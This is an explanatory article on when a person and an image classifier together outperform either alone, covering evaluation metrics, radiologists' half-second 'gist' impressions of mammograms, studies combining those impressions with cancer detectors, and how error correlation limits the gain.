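# When a person and an image classifier together beat either alone

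## What does it mean for a person and a classifier to beat either alone?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cancer" or "no cancer" for a mammogram, or one of several shapes for a galaxy. People also classify images, as when radiologists read scans or security officers check X-rays of baggage. A person and a program given the same images usually make some different mistakes, so together they could be more accurate than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity. Most of the evidence comes from medical images, and the central case combines an expert's quick impression of the whole image with a machine's systematic search of its parts.

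To tell whether a pair has achieved complementarity, we have to measure how well the person, the classifier and the pair each perform. Counting correct answers, the obvious method, works badly for rare diseases.

### Scores and how to grade them

Most current image classifiers are neural networks. Developers train a network on many images whose class they know, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the known answers. Given a new image, the trained network outputs a score for each class. With two classes, such as normal and abnormal, a single score is enough, say from 0 to 100, where higher means more likely abnormal. To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose an operating point, the score above which the program labels an image abnormal.

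Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women by mammography and 10 of them have cancer. With the operating point at 30, the classifier flags 8 of the 10 cancers and 99 of the 990 normal images. Its sensitivity (the share of abnormal images it calls abnormal) is 80%, and its specificity (the share of normal images it calls normal) is 90%. The clinic then raises the operating point to 60 without changing the program or its scores. The classifier now flags 6 cancers and 30 normal images, so sensitivity drops to 60% and specificity rises to 97%.

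Which setting is better depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and so helps surgeons choose between conservative and advanced surgery. Experts often recommend an operating point of 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one on a cancer. At that setting, among 894 patients, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones.

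The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well the scores separate cancers from normal images without fixing an operating point. The clinic's 10 cancers and 990 normal images make 9,900 pairs of one cancer and one normal image. If the cancer has the higher score in 9,207 of those pairs, the AUC is 0.93. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Among images to which a well-calibrated classifier gives a 20% chance of cancer, about 20 in 100 are cancers. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change that figure, although no patient would then reach the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. Calibration matters a good deal for pairs because, when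 the person and the classifier disagree, the natural choice is to side with whichever is more confident, and that works only if greater confidence means a greater chance of being right.

Accuracy, the share of all images judged correctly, depends heavily on how common the disease is. At the operating point of 30, the clinic's classifier is right on 899 of 1,000 images. A program that called every image normal would be right on 990 but would find no cancer. For this reason, screening studies usually report sensitivity and specificity, or the AUC. These measures also apply to a reader, a person who judges images. A radiologist who rates suspicion from 0 to 100 has an AUC and an operating point, even if the operating point was never recorded.

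### Complementarity and augmentation

There are two things a study might mean by "people and AI do better together". Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, separate them. Augmentation means that the pair outperforms the person alone. Complementarity, for which they use the word "synergy", means that the pair outperforms the person alone and the machine alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, put the stricter condition as an inequality between error rates, or losses:

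$$L_{\text{pair}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\ L_{\text{classifier}})$$

A person and a classifier beat either alone when they are more accurate together than each is separately. This is a weak condition. Any improvement counts, however small it is and however much longer the pair takes, so a person and a classifier who both perform poorly can meet it by performing slightly less poorly together.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people did two tasks with the same interface and an AI system of the same accuracy. On images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction 90%, which is complementarity because the pair beat either alone. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the pair 69%, so the pair did worse than the AI alone. Comparing only people with and without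 help would miss this difference, because help improved their accuracy by 14 percentage points on the reviews and only 9 on the birds.

The same thing happens with experts and medical scans. In *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) had 61 readers from 17 countries judge prostate scans from 360 men, with each reader taking a share. Every reader judged the same scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once unaided and once with a map of suspicious spots and an overall score from the program. The reference standard, which is the evidence a study takes as the truth about an image, came from biopsies or surgical specimens, or from at least three years of follow-up for men without cancer. The readers' AUC rose from 0.882 to 0.916 with the program's help. Sensitivity and specificity both went up, so the readers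 had not just become more inclined to call cancer. The program alone scored 0.947, so its help closed about half of the gap between the unaided readers and the program. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because the assisted readers did better than the unaided readers but worse than the program alone.

That study reports enough to make the comparison, but studies often don't. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen physicians to look for eight kinds of abnormality in 750 ultrasound images, with and without a commercial program. The physicians' AUC rose from 0.689 to 0.909 with the program, a very large improvement, but the paper gives no AUC for the program alone. Morisset and colleagues nevertheless suggest "a human-AI synergy", because physicians corrected 30% of the program's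 misses and about a quarter of its false alarms.

The physicians may also have overruled the program where it was right, and the paper doesn't report how often they did. The program differed from the reference standard in 12% of cases. If "cases" means images, it was right on about 88% of them. The assisted physicians were also right on about 88%, based on their sensitivity of 88.5% for the 250 abnormal images and specificity of 87.9% for the 500 normal ones. By this rough comparison, the physicians may have slightly raised the program's accuracy, slightly lowered it, or left it unchanged.

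Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, gathered 1,955 comparisons from experiments with generative AI, a neighbouring field, and only 171 of them also tested the AI alone. Augmentation is still worth measuring where law or ethics requires a person to make the decision. Where there is no such requirement and only accuracy matters, a hospital with the prostate program would do better to use the program's score alone.

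### Who is right on which image

Averages for the person and the program do not reveal how much a pair could gain. For that, one has to go image by image and sort the results into four cells. Take 1,000 images:

| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 750 | 100 | 850 |
| Person wrong | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

The person scores 85% and the classifier 87%. At least one of them is right on 970 of the 1,000 images, so a pair that used the right answer whenever either had it would score 97%. This is the either-right ceiling.

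Suppose the pair keeps every answer on which the two agree. With only two classes, they agree on 780 images, 750 of them correctly. To beat the classifier's 870 correct answers, the pair must get more than 120 of the 220 disagreements right, or about 55%. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would get about 110 right and give an overall accuracy of 86%, between the person's and the classifier's. Getting 150 right would give 90%.

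Suppose the person overrules the classifier on 60 images and is right on 40 and wrong on 20. Compared with the classifier alone, the pair gains 40 correct answers and loses 20, ending with 890. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove the general version. When the machine is the more accurate of the two and the pair keeps every answer they agree on, the pair beats either alone exactly when the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the final decision sides with the person against it. The person can be much less accurate than the machine overall, provided they overrule it selectively enough.

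The ceiling is easy to overrate because it assumes a judge who already knows the truth, and part of it comes from luck. If the 87% classifier were paired with a coin instead of a person, the coin would land on the right answer for about half of the classifier's 130 errors, raising the ceiling to 93.5%. Nobody could achieve any of that gain in practice, because nothing about the coin shows when it is right.

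Campagner and colleagues compiled counts from clinical studies, which we can use to compare the ceilings with actual results. In the two studies below, clinicians gave an answer, saw a program's answer, and then gave a final one. The program was simulated in the knee study and real in the endoscopy study. The counts are of single readings, so each image is counted once for each clinician who judged it.

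| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 958 | 6,637 |
| Only the clinician right | 223 | 1,494 |
| Only the program right | 284 | 1,078 |
| Neither right | 83 | 1,371 |
| Clinician alone | 76% | 77% |
| Program alone | 80% | 73% |
| Either-right ceiling | 95% | 87% |
| Clinician's final answer | 77% | 80% |

The knee study had a higher ceiling than the endoscopy study but a worse outcome. Its radiologists needed to settle more than 284 of 507 disagreements correctly to beat the program, but they settled only 248 correctly and finished below it. The endoscopists needed more than 1,494 of 2,572 and settled 1,781 correctly. They also changed some answers that they had shared with the program, which improved 245 readings and worsened 173. The ceiling therefore limits only a pair that chooses between the two original answers, because a person who reconsiders can reach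 an answer that neither gave at first. In these data, such changes account for little of the gain.

A low ceiling, on the other hand, does show that a pair can gain little by choosing between its members' answers. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a language model and a panel of people on questions of knowledge, reasoning and deception rather than on images. The model was right on 68.9% of the questions. The people were right where the model was wrong on just 8.9%, which puts the ceiling near 78%. Choosing between the two by their stated confidence brought the pair to 69.3%, a gain of only 0.4 points out of a possible 8.9, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

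A table of this kind treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equal errors, so a screening programme needs separate tables for abnormal and normal images. With a single table, a pair could appear to beat either alone by clearing more healthy people while missing more of the sick. Nobody can fill in the cells until the correct answers are known. Ferrario and colleagues make this point about complementarity in general, which they say describes a record of past cases. A radiologist who disagrees with the program about a new scan cannot look up which cell the scan belongs to.

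### Three ways to make a pair

The person and the classifier therefore need a way to settle disagreements without knowing the correct answer. In one arrangement, they judge every image separately, and a fixed rule, such as averaging their scores, combines their judgements. In another, the classifier decides some of the images and a person reads the rest. In the arrangement most familiar from hospitals, the person sees the classifier's answer before deciding, as the readers did in the prostate, ultrasound, knee and endoscopy studies. These arrangements can also be mixed. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a system that, for each image, either decides alone, hands the image to a clinician, or hands it over with advice.

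## What can a half-second glance add to a machine's local search?

A person can improve on a classifier only by noticing something that the classifier misses. For mammograms, psychologists have closely studied one candidate, the radiologist's first impression. Radiologists often report that a scan looks bad the moment it appears, before they have found anything wrong in it. To measure this impression, researchers show a mammogram for about half a second and ask the radiologist to rate how abnormal it looked. They call this rating the gist signal. Many detection programs examine the breast region by region for a tumour, so they may lack whatever information the glance provides.

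### What radiologists can tell from a glance

In 2013 the psychologist Karla Evans and colleagues reported that radiologists could tell normal from abnormal mammograms better than chance after seeing them for a quarter of a second, while people without medical training could not. *A half second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) describes four experiments that investigated what radiologists were picking up, with 49 breast radiologists taking part. The team used 120 cases, half of them with cancers chosen to be subtle. In each trial a cross appeared for half a second, then the mammogram for half a second, then a white outline of the breast, which cut off further visual processing. In most of the experiments, the radiologists clicked on the most likely place for an abnormality, even if they thought there was none. They then rated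 the case on a scale of 0 to 100.

Evans and colleagues give their results as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence for abnormal images and the average for normal images, in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the reader is guessing. With a d′ of 1, a reader who makes both kinds of error at the same rate is right on about 69% of both abnormal and normal images, and the AUC is about 0.76.

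| What the radiologists saw for half a second | d′ |
|---|---|
| Both breasts, one with a cancer | 1.14 |
| One breast, with a cancer | 1.16 |
| One breast without a cancer, from a woman with cancer in the other | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 |
| Both breasts, coarse patterns only | 0.26 |
| A small patch containing the cancer | 1.47 |
| A small patch from elsewhere in the same breast | 0.33 |
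| A small patch from the opposite breast | 0.40 |

When both breasts were on the screen, the radiologists' clicks landed on the cancer 21% of the time, which was not significantly better than the 18% expected from random clicks. So the radiologists could tell that something was wrong without being able to point to it. They did better than chance even on the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other, and on patches of tissue that contained no tumour.

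Evans and colleagues tested whether the readers were simply noticing a difference between the left and right breasts, or judging density, since women with dense breasts have a higher risk of cancer. The readers did just as well when they saw only one breast. Two other radiologists rated the density of every image, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the glance ratings. Density is harder to rule out as an explanation for the result with the healthy opposite breast, because a reader who judged by density alone could have reached a d′ about as high as the one observed.

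The patch results suggest that the evidence is faint in any one place but present throughout the tissue. Each patch showed about an eighth of a breast. If eight patches gave independent evidence, combining them would multiply d′ by √8, or about 2.8, raising it from 0.40 to 1.13. Readers who saw the whole opposite breast reached only 0.59. Either the regions largely repeat the same evidence, or readers can't take all of it in at a glance.

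Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, repeated the experiment with 23 readers and 200 images of single breasts, and added scans taken two years before a cancer was diagnosed. Readers distinguished visible cancers from scans of women who stayed healthy with a median AUC of 0.81. The median was about 0.65 for healthy breasts opposite a cancer, and also for earlier scans in which experts could find signs of the cancer in hindsight. For earlier scans with no visible sign, the median was 0.555, and 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5. This effect is small, since a typical reader shown one of these scans and one from a woman who stayed healthy would give the higher rating to the first about 11 times in 20.

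A longer look does not clearly improve a radiologist's first impression. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, compared 16 radiologists who had half a second with 11 others who could look for as long as they liked but had to report a first impression. The second group took about 5.5 seconds per image and did better by d′ but not clearly better by AUC, so Raat and colleagues conclude there was no consistent gain or loss. Careful reading does seem to help. They cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists who could examine the mammograms freely reached a d′ of 1.9.

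A single reader's glance is also very noisy. In Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 readers rated the same 160 mammograms twice, about seven weeks apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the median agreement between a reader's first and second ratings was 0.52, and agreement between different readers was 0.31. When the team averaged the ratings of all 39 readers, agreement between the two rounds was 0.96. The images therefore contain something stable, but a single reader detects it only some of the time.

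Gandomkar and colleagues also looked at the extremes of each reader's first-impression ratings. A quarter of the images showed a cancer, a quarter were normal, and the rest came from women diagnosed later. Of the 20 images that a reader rated most abnormal, 11 on average showed a cancer and 2 were normal, so a high rating is a reason for suspicion. Of the 20 rated least abnormal, 5 showed a cancer and 4 were normal, about what a random draw would give, so a low rating is no reason to stop looking.

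### Does the glance point to a place?

Early research on glances at medical images treated the glance as a guide to where to look next. In 1975 Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second and found a d′ of about 1, against 2.5 with free viewing. In the model they developed with colleagues, an expert first takes in the whole image and compares it with a learned picture of what normal looks like. Deviations draw the eye, and the expert then inspects those places closely and scans for anything the first look missed.

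Eye tracking supports this account. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* cites a study by Kundel and colleagues in which radiologists looked at two-thirds of breast cancers within the first second. Kundel's first stage lasts about that long. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, a review of such studies, notes that attention can shift faster and more often than the eyes can, so an expert may have found the tumour before looking straight at it.

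Evans and colleagues propose that a glance can provide a signal that doesn't indicate location. Brennan and colleagues use everyday scenes to show how this differs from a signal that does. You can tell from a glance at a kitchen roughly where to look for the toaster. You can also tell from a glance at a shelf of textbooks that it probably holds no romance novels, but the glance wouldn't help you find one if it were there.

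A radiologist's half-second glance could add new information to the machine's search if it gives a general impression of the tissue. A glance that only tells the radiologist where to look adds little, because the machine already searches the whole image.

The healthy opposite breast is the best evidence for a signal that isn't tied to a location, because it has no tumour to see. The clicks are weaker evidence, because the fourteen readers hit the cancer 21% of the time, against 18% by chance, and those hits could easily include a few real sightings. Brennan and colleagues also checked for lucky sightings. If readers were spotting the tumour by luck, large tumours and those near the centre of the screen should have received higher ratings, but they did not. That check used the averaged ratings of only the two best readers and 40 images of each kind, so it could have missed a modest effect.

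Both kinds of information probably contribute to the glance rating when a cancer is visible. In the single-breast experiment, d′ was 1.16 for the breast with the tumour and 0.59 for the opposite one, and the tumour is the obvious explanation for the difference. So a high glance rating for a visible cancer partly reflects the tumour itself, which a detection program also searches for.

### How a detector searches piece by piece

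Shen and colleagues published a program in 2019 that inspects mammograms locally. Its core is a neural network that examines a patch of 224 by 224 pixels and gives a probability for each of five classes: benign calcification, malignant calcification, benign mass, malignant mass, and background. The team started with a network trained on everyday photographs and retrained it on patches from mammograms in which experts had marked the lesions.

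The program then moves this patch classifier across and down the mammogram. At each position it records the five probabilities, producing five coarse maps of the breast, one for each class. A bright spot on the "malignant mass" map marks a region that resembles a malignant mass. Further layers of the network condense the maps into a single score for the whole image. These layers discard position because a malignant mass means cancer wherever it is in the breast.

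The way the patch classifier is trained could lead the program to miss a faint signal spread through the tissue. A patch without a lesion counts as background whether it comes from a healthy woman or from a woman with a tumour a few centimetres away. The network is therefore not trained to tell these patches apart, although radiologists can do so with a d′ of 0.33.

The other is the way the program pools its evidence. Suppose a breast has eight regions, each giving an independent suspicion score with a standard deviation of 1. In one kind of abnormal breast, a tumour raises the score of a single region by 3. In another, the whole tissue is slightly unusual, and every region's score rises by 0.35. The program could judge the breast by its highest regional score or by the sum of all eight. For this simplified case, we can calculate the resulting d′:

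| | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| One region raised by 3 | about 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Every region raised by 0.35 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

Taking the highest score works well for a tumour because it ignores the seven normal regions, whose random variation would otherwise add noise to the result. But when every region is slightly unusual, ignoring all but one discards most of the evidence. A program built to find tumours will tend to use the highest score.

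Real networks are less rigid than this. The upper layers of Shen's program learn how to combine the maps, and its developers finished by training all the layers together on whole mammograms, labelled only as cancer or not. At that stage, the program could have learned something about the general look of the tissue. But when researchers traced which pixels had most influenced its decisions, they found them in or close to the tumours, which suggests it still relied mainly on local signs.

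### Adding the glance to a careful reading

In 2021 a team at the University of Sydney used this program to test whether a glance contains information that local inspection lacks. The team first had 19 breast radiologists judge 60 cases, 19 with cancer and 41 normal. One of the two radiologists who originally screened each woman with cancer had missed it, so these were hard cases. The participants rated every case from 0 to 100 after a half-second glance. Later they read the cases again in the usual way, without being told they were the same ones, and rated them from 1 (no significant abnormality) to 5 (malignant).

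The mean AUC was 0.771 for the glance and 0.895 for the careful reading. The team then tested whether the two ratings were correlated. They analyzed cancers and normal cases separately because both ratings are higher for cancers, and that alone would produce a correlation. Among the cancers, the correlation was 0.012 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12), so a cancer that looked bad at a glance was no more likely than any other to look bad on careful reading. Among the normal cases, it was 0.238, so a case that looked bad at a glance was slightly more likely to look bad to the same radiologist later.

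Noise accounts for some of the weak correlation between glance and careful ratings. Because a reader's glance ratings correlate with each other at only about 0.5, a true correlation of 0.30 with the careful rating would be measured as roughly 0.2. But even the upper end of the interval for cancers is below that, so a strong link is unlikely. The skills also seem to be separate. Radiologists who did well at a glance did not reliably do well on careful reading, and experience affected only careful reading.

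The team combined the two ratings by multiplying them. This raised the AUC by about 3% on average. The change for individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 2.8% to a gain of 14.4%, and only two of the 19 got worse. When the team averaged the ratings of all 19 readers first, the AUC was 0.85 for the glance, 0.93 for the careful reading and 0.96 for their product.

Much of this gain may come from the rating scale. With only five levels for the careful rating, many cancers must have tied with normal cases, and the AUC counts each tie as half right. Multiplying by a glance rating from 0 to 100 breaks nearly all the ties, and any signal better than guessing will break more of them correctly than not. Radiologists who gave their careful ratings on a 100-point scale might have broken the ties themselves, perhaps more accurately. To show that the glance adds something to a careful reading, the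 experiment would need to use the finer scale for both.

### Adding the glance to a detector

For the second experiment, the Sydney team recruited 53 radiologists at conferences and had them glance at 80 cases: 20 cancers, 40 benign abnormalities and 20 normal mammograms. The machine was Shen's program, which the team had trained further on 4,500 Australian screening cases. They combined its score with the glance rating using a support vector machine. Each case is a point on a plane, with the program's score on one axis and the glance rating on the other, and the method learns a curve that separates cancers from the rest. The team trained the support vector machine on 79 cases, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for every case.

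| | AUC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Glance, averaged over 53 radiologists | 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.86 |
| Program alone | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.89 |
| Both combined | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.94 |

The combination beat both of its parts by a wide margin. If the glance counts as the person's judgement, this is complementarity. But a hospital would otherwise give the radiologist more than half a second. Nobody read these 80 cases carefully, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the program and a glance together would beat a radiologist working normally. On the other set of cases, careful readers averaged 0.895.

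The figure of 0.88 also depends on averaging 53 people. When the team trained a separate combination for each radiologist, adding the glance improved the program for 34 of the 53. The mean gain was about 3%, and individual results ranged from a 5.8% loss to a 14% gain. A typical result with one radiologist would therefore be an AUC of 0.81 or 0.82 instead of 0.79. Averaging a few readers would recover part of the difference. Gandomkar and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.31 between readers, and from that the standard formula for averages gives a reliability of about 0.69 for five readers and 0.95 for 39.

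A clinic could instead pick radiologists who are good at glancing. The gains came from readers whose glance alone had an AUC of about 0.635 or more. However, the team found this threshold on the same 80 cases they used to measure the gain, so a reader who happened to do well on those cases would appear both good at glancing and helpful to the machine. Some evidence suggests that readers differ consistently. Gandomkar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between readers' AUCs in the two rounds, although both rounds used the same images.

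The sample included only 20 cancers, so the confidence intervals are wide. It was also unusual in that half of the cases had a benign abnormality, and the team chose 20 of those because at least a third of earlier readers had found them suspicious. A program that searches for lesions will often flag a harmless one that looks malignant, and a general impression of the tissue might correct that error. Such corrections would improve the overall result more in this test than in ordinary screening, where most women have normal scans.

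It is also uncertain whether the program lacked a view of the whole breast. The Sydney researchers argue that training on whole images changed the patch classifier only slightly, because the adjustments at each step were tiny. But their own additional training went through the Australian cases 300 times, so those adjustments could have added up. The program also scored only 0.79 on this test, compared with 0.95 on a public set of mammograms, which left plenty of room for almost any useful second opinion to improve the result.

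### Sixteen weaker classifiers

*Human Gist Processing Augments Deep Learning Breast Cancer Risk Assessment*, an earlier study by Wurster, Sitek and colleagues (2019), reported an even larger gain. It reused glance ratings from the single-breast experiment by Evans and colleagues, averaged over ten radiologists. The ratings covered 83 usable images, 42 with a cancer and 41 without.

The team had too few images to train a network from scratch, so they used two networks already trained on everyday photographs, without changing them. Each network converts an image into a list of numbers that describe its visual features, 1,536 for one network and 4,096 for the other. A simpler program then learned to separate cancers from normal images using these numbers. The team combined the two networks with two such programs and four ways of preparing the images, which made 16 systems. They added the glance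 as two more numbers at the end of the list, one for whether the radiologists' average rating classed the image as abnormal and one for how far that rating was from the midpoint of the scale.

In Wurster and colleagues' study, adding the radiologists' half-second glance raised the mean AUC of the 16 systems from 0.656 to 0.814. The best system went from 0.681 to 0.899. The glance alone had an AUC of 0.809.

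On average, the combination scored 0.814, far above the classifiers alone but barely above the glance alone, which scored 0.809. The evidence for complementarity comes from the ten combinations that scored above 0.809, especially the one that reached 0.899. However, the best of 16 results on 83 images is likely to be partly lucky. The typical random error in these AUCs was about 0.05, so if all 16 combinations had a true AUC of 0.814 and independent errors, the top score would be about 0.90 by chance. Their errors were not independent because they shared the same images, so luck would account for less, but a fair test would have needed new images.

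A more serious problem with the figure for the glance alone is that Wurster and colleagues seem to have scored the radiologists on yes-or-no answers, while the classifiers also received the strength of the ratings. At the midpoint of the scale, the averaged radiologists had a sensitivity of 69.0% and a specificity of 92.7%. The average of the two is 0.809, which is the AUC of a reader who answers only yes or no. If the evidence follows bell curves of equal width, that sensitivity and specificity correspond to a d′ of about 1.95 and an AUC of about 0.92. On that estimate, the averaged glance alone would have beaten all 16 combinations.

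The classifiers were also ill-suited to detecting the signal themselves. They had been trained on photographs of objects and animals, and they required images shrunk to 299 or 224 pixels on each side. Evans and colleagues had found that the glance depends on fine detail, with a d′ of 0.97 when only fine detail remained and 0.26 when only coarse patterns did. An image 299 pixels high can show at most about 150 alternations of light and dark from top to bottom. If the mammograms in that experiment filled the height of the screen, the fine-detail version kept only patterns with more than about 140 alternations, and shrinking the images would have removed nearly all of these. The glance may therefore have improved these classifiers by supplying information that a higher-resolution image would have given them.

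### Can a machine take the glance as well?

If the signal is a property of the image, a program should be able to measure it without a radiologist. Siviengphanom, Lewis and colleagues (2023), in *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression*, tried this with simple statistics. They chose 13 readers who had done well in an earlier glance experiment, had them rate 4,191 mammograms, and averaged the ratings for each image. They then calculated 130 numbers for each image from the whole area of the breast, without searching for lesions. Twenty describe the overall spread of brightness, and the other 110 describe texture by counting how often a pixel of one brightness lies a certain distance from a pixel of another.

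A program learned from these numbers to tell the quarter of images with the highest glance ratings from the quarter with the lowest, reaching an AUC of 0.79. The most useful numbers measured how widely the brightness values spread and how lopsided the brightness and texture patterns were. The team left out the middle half of the images, where the ratings were less extreme, so the program would do worse on an ordinary mix of images.

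The program did worst among mammograms with a visible cancer, where its AUC was 0.69, compared with 0.82 among normal mammograms and 0.83 among earlier scans with no visible sign of cancer. Siviengphanom and colleagues suggest that this is because only 71 of the cancers had low ratings, which left the program few examples to learn from. Another possible explanation is that readers sometimes glimpse the tumour itself, which would barely change statistics for the whole breast.

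Predicting a radiologist's impression is different from predicting cancer. The program could have learned which healthy breasts tend to alarm radiologists, and a detector would gain nothing from copying those false alarms. The program's predictions would be useful only if they improved a detector's accuracy on cases with known outcomes, which this study did not test.

The counts that Siviengphanom and colleagues report also allow a larger check of whether a glance picks up a signal before a cancer is visible. Of the 755 scans taken two years before diagnosis with no visible sign, 12% were in the quarter with the highest ratings, compared with 11% of the 1,409 normal scans. The lowest quarter included 29% of the earlier scans and 35% of the normal ones. Among visible cancers, 59% were in the highest quarter. These readers were good at glancing, and averaging had removed most of their noise.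 Since even their ratings barely separated women who would develop cancer from women who would not, a glance mostly picks up cancers that are already visible.

Changing the image may strengthen the early signal. Raat and Evans (2023), in *Early signs of cancer present in the fine detail of mammograms*, showed 34 radiologists mammograms with coarse patterns filtered out at four strengths. The weakest and second-strongest filters improved performance on scans taken years before a visible cancer, while the other two lowered overall performance. A real benefit would probably change more smoothly with filter strength, so the result needs repeating.

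People can also learn the signal without anyone explaining what to look for. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 people without medical training nine practice sessions in which the only feedback was the correct category of each mammogram. Afterwards, 12 of them had improved on every category, including mammograms with no visible lesion. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* reports a similar result for 20 novices briefly trained on microscope images of tissue. A neural network that trains on whole mammograms receives the same kind of feedback, usually for far more images than a volunteer could see in nine sessions. Wurster and colleagues cite one such network from 2019 that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer from her mammogram.

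No published test seems to have combined a radiologist's glance with a detector from 2025 or 2026 that takes in the whole mammogram in full detail. The gain would probably be smaller than in the Sydney experiment, because such a detector could learn much of the texture that a glance picks up. The gain might still be worthwhile if the glance and the detector made mistakes on different images. The Sydney team found almost no correlation between glances and careful readings of cancers, but both were judgements by people. A network that had learned to use the whole breast could agree with the glance much more often.

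## How different must their errors be?

A person adds less to a classifier the more often the two are wrong about the same images. The more closely matched they are in skill, the more their errors can overlap before combining their judgments stops helping. Two equally skilled judges gain something from each other unless their errors coincide completely. When one judge's d′ is twice the other's, a moderate overlap is enough to make the weaker judge useless.

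### Two noisy signals

Suppose a radiologist and a program each give every mammogram a suspicion score. Each judge's scores form one bell curve for normal images and another, equally wide, for cancers, and the distance between the two curves is that judge's d′. The spread within each curve is noise, which arises when, for example, a tumour is unusually faint or a healthy breast contains a suspicious shadow. The error correlation, r, measures how closely the noise in the two judges' scores moves together among images of the same true class. If r is 0, a healthy breast that gets a high score from the program is no more likely than any other to get one from the radiologist. If r is 1, the same breasts mislead both judges to the same degree.

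Let the radiologist's d′ be $d_1$ and the program's $d_2$, and suppose the program is the better judge. Part of the radiologist's score is predictable from the program's, so we subtract r times the program's score from it. The noise in the remainder has nothing to do with the program's noise, and its variance is $1 - r^2$. The average remainder for cancers differs from the average for normal images by $d_1 - r d_2$. When two signals have unrelated noise, the square of their combined d′ is the sum of the squares of the separate ones. The best possible combination therefore has

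$$d_{\text{pair}}^2 = d_2^2 + \frac{(d_1 - r d_2)^2}{1 - r^2} = \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 - 2 r d_1 d_2}{1 - r^2}$$

The fraction in the middle expression is the radiologist's contribution. It falls to zero when r equals $d_1/d_2$, the ratio of the weaker d′ to the stronger. At this break-even point, the radiologist's score is just a noisier version of the program's.

In the Sydney experiment with 53 radiologists, the averaged glance had an AUC of 0.76 and the program 0.79. These correspond to d′ values of about 1.00 and 1.14, so the break-even correlation is about 0.88. The formula gives these results for the pair:

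| Error correlation | AUC of the pair |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.858 |
| 0.25 | 0.832 |
| 0.5 | 0.810 |
| 0.75 | 0.794 |
| 0.88 | 0.790 |
| 0.95 | 0.796 |

Unrelated errors would raise the AUC from 0.79 to about 0.86, but a correlation of 0.5 between the errors would remove about 70% of that gain. The Sydney team measured 0.88, which is higher than the formula predicts even for unrelated errors. The test included only 20 cancers, so chance could easily explain the difference.

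Past the break-even point, the gain slowly returns but is hard to use. The radiologist's remainder is lower for cancers than for normal images, so the best combination subtracts it. Suppose dense tissue raises both judges' scores, and the radiologist responds to density as strongly as the program does but less strongly to tumours. A high score from the radiologist then mainly indicates dense tissue, and subtracting some of it corrects the program's score for density. To do this safely, a clinic would need a very precise estimate of the correlation, and it would have to treat a radiologist's suspicion as evidence against cancer. In practice, the gain ends at break-even, or sooner if the pair weights the scores badly. A plain average of these two scores would beat the program only while r was below about 0.76.

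### Why cancers and normal images need separate correlations

The formula needs the correlation between the two judges' scores among images of the same true class. Pooling cancers and normal images can inflate it, because both judges score cancers higher. If the radiologist and program above had unrelated errors, their scores would still have a correlation of 0.22 on a test set that was half cancers. For two better judges, each with a d′ of 2.5, it would be 0.61, and anyone who took that for shared error would wrongly conclude that combining them would help little.

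In ordinary screening, about 1 woman in 100 has cancer. Because normal images far outnumber cancers, the pooled figure hardly reflects whether the two judges miss the same tumours.

The correlation can differ between the classes, as it did when the Sydney team compared glances with careful readings. The correlation among cancers determines how many tumours both judges miss, while the correlation among normal images determines how many false alarms they share. A clinic that recalls every woman either judge flags would want the two to miss different tumours but raise the same false alarms, since two false alarms about the same woman lead to only one recall.

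The calculation is simpler when the judges give only yes-or-no answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the overlap by how much more often the two are wrong together than they would be if their errors were unrelated. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the person was wrong on 150, the classifier on 130, and both on 30. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 19.5 images on average. With the two accuracies fixed, each additional image that both get wrong lowers the either-right ceiling by one image, so the excess overlap lowered it by about 10 images out of 1,000.

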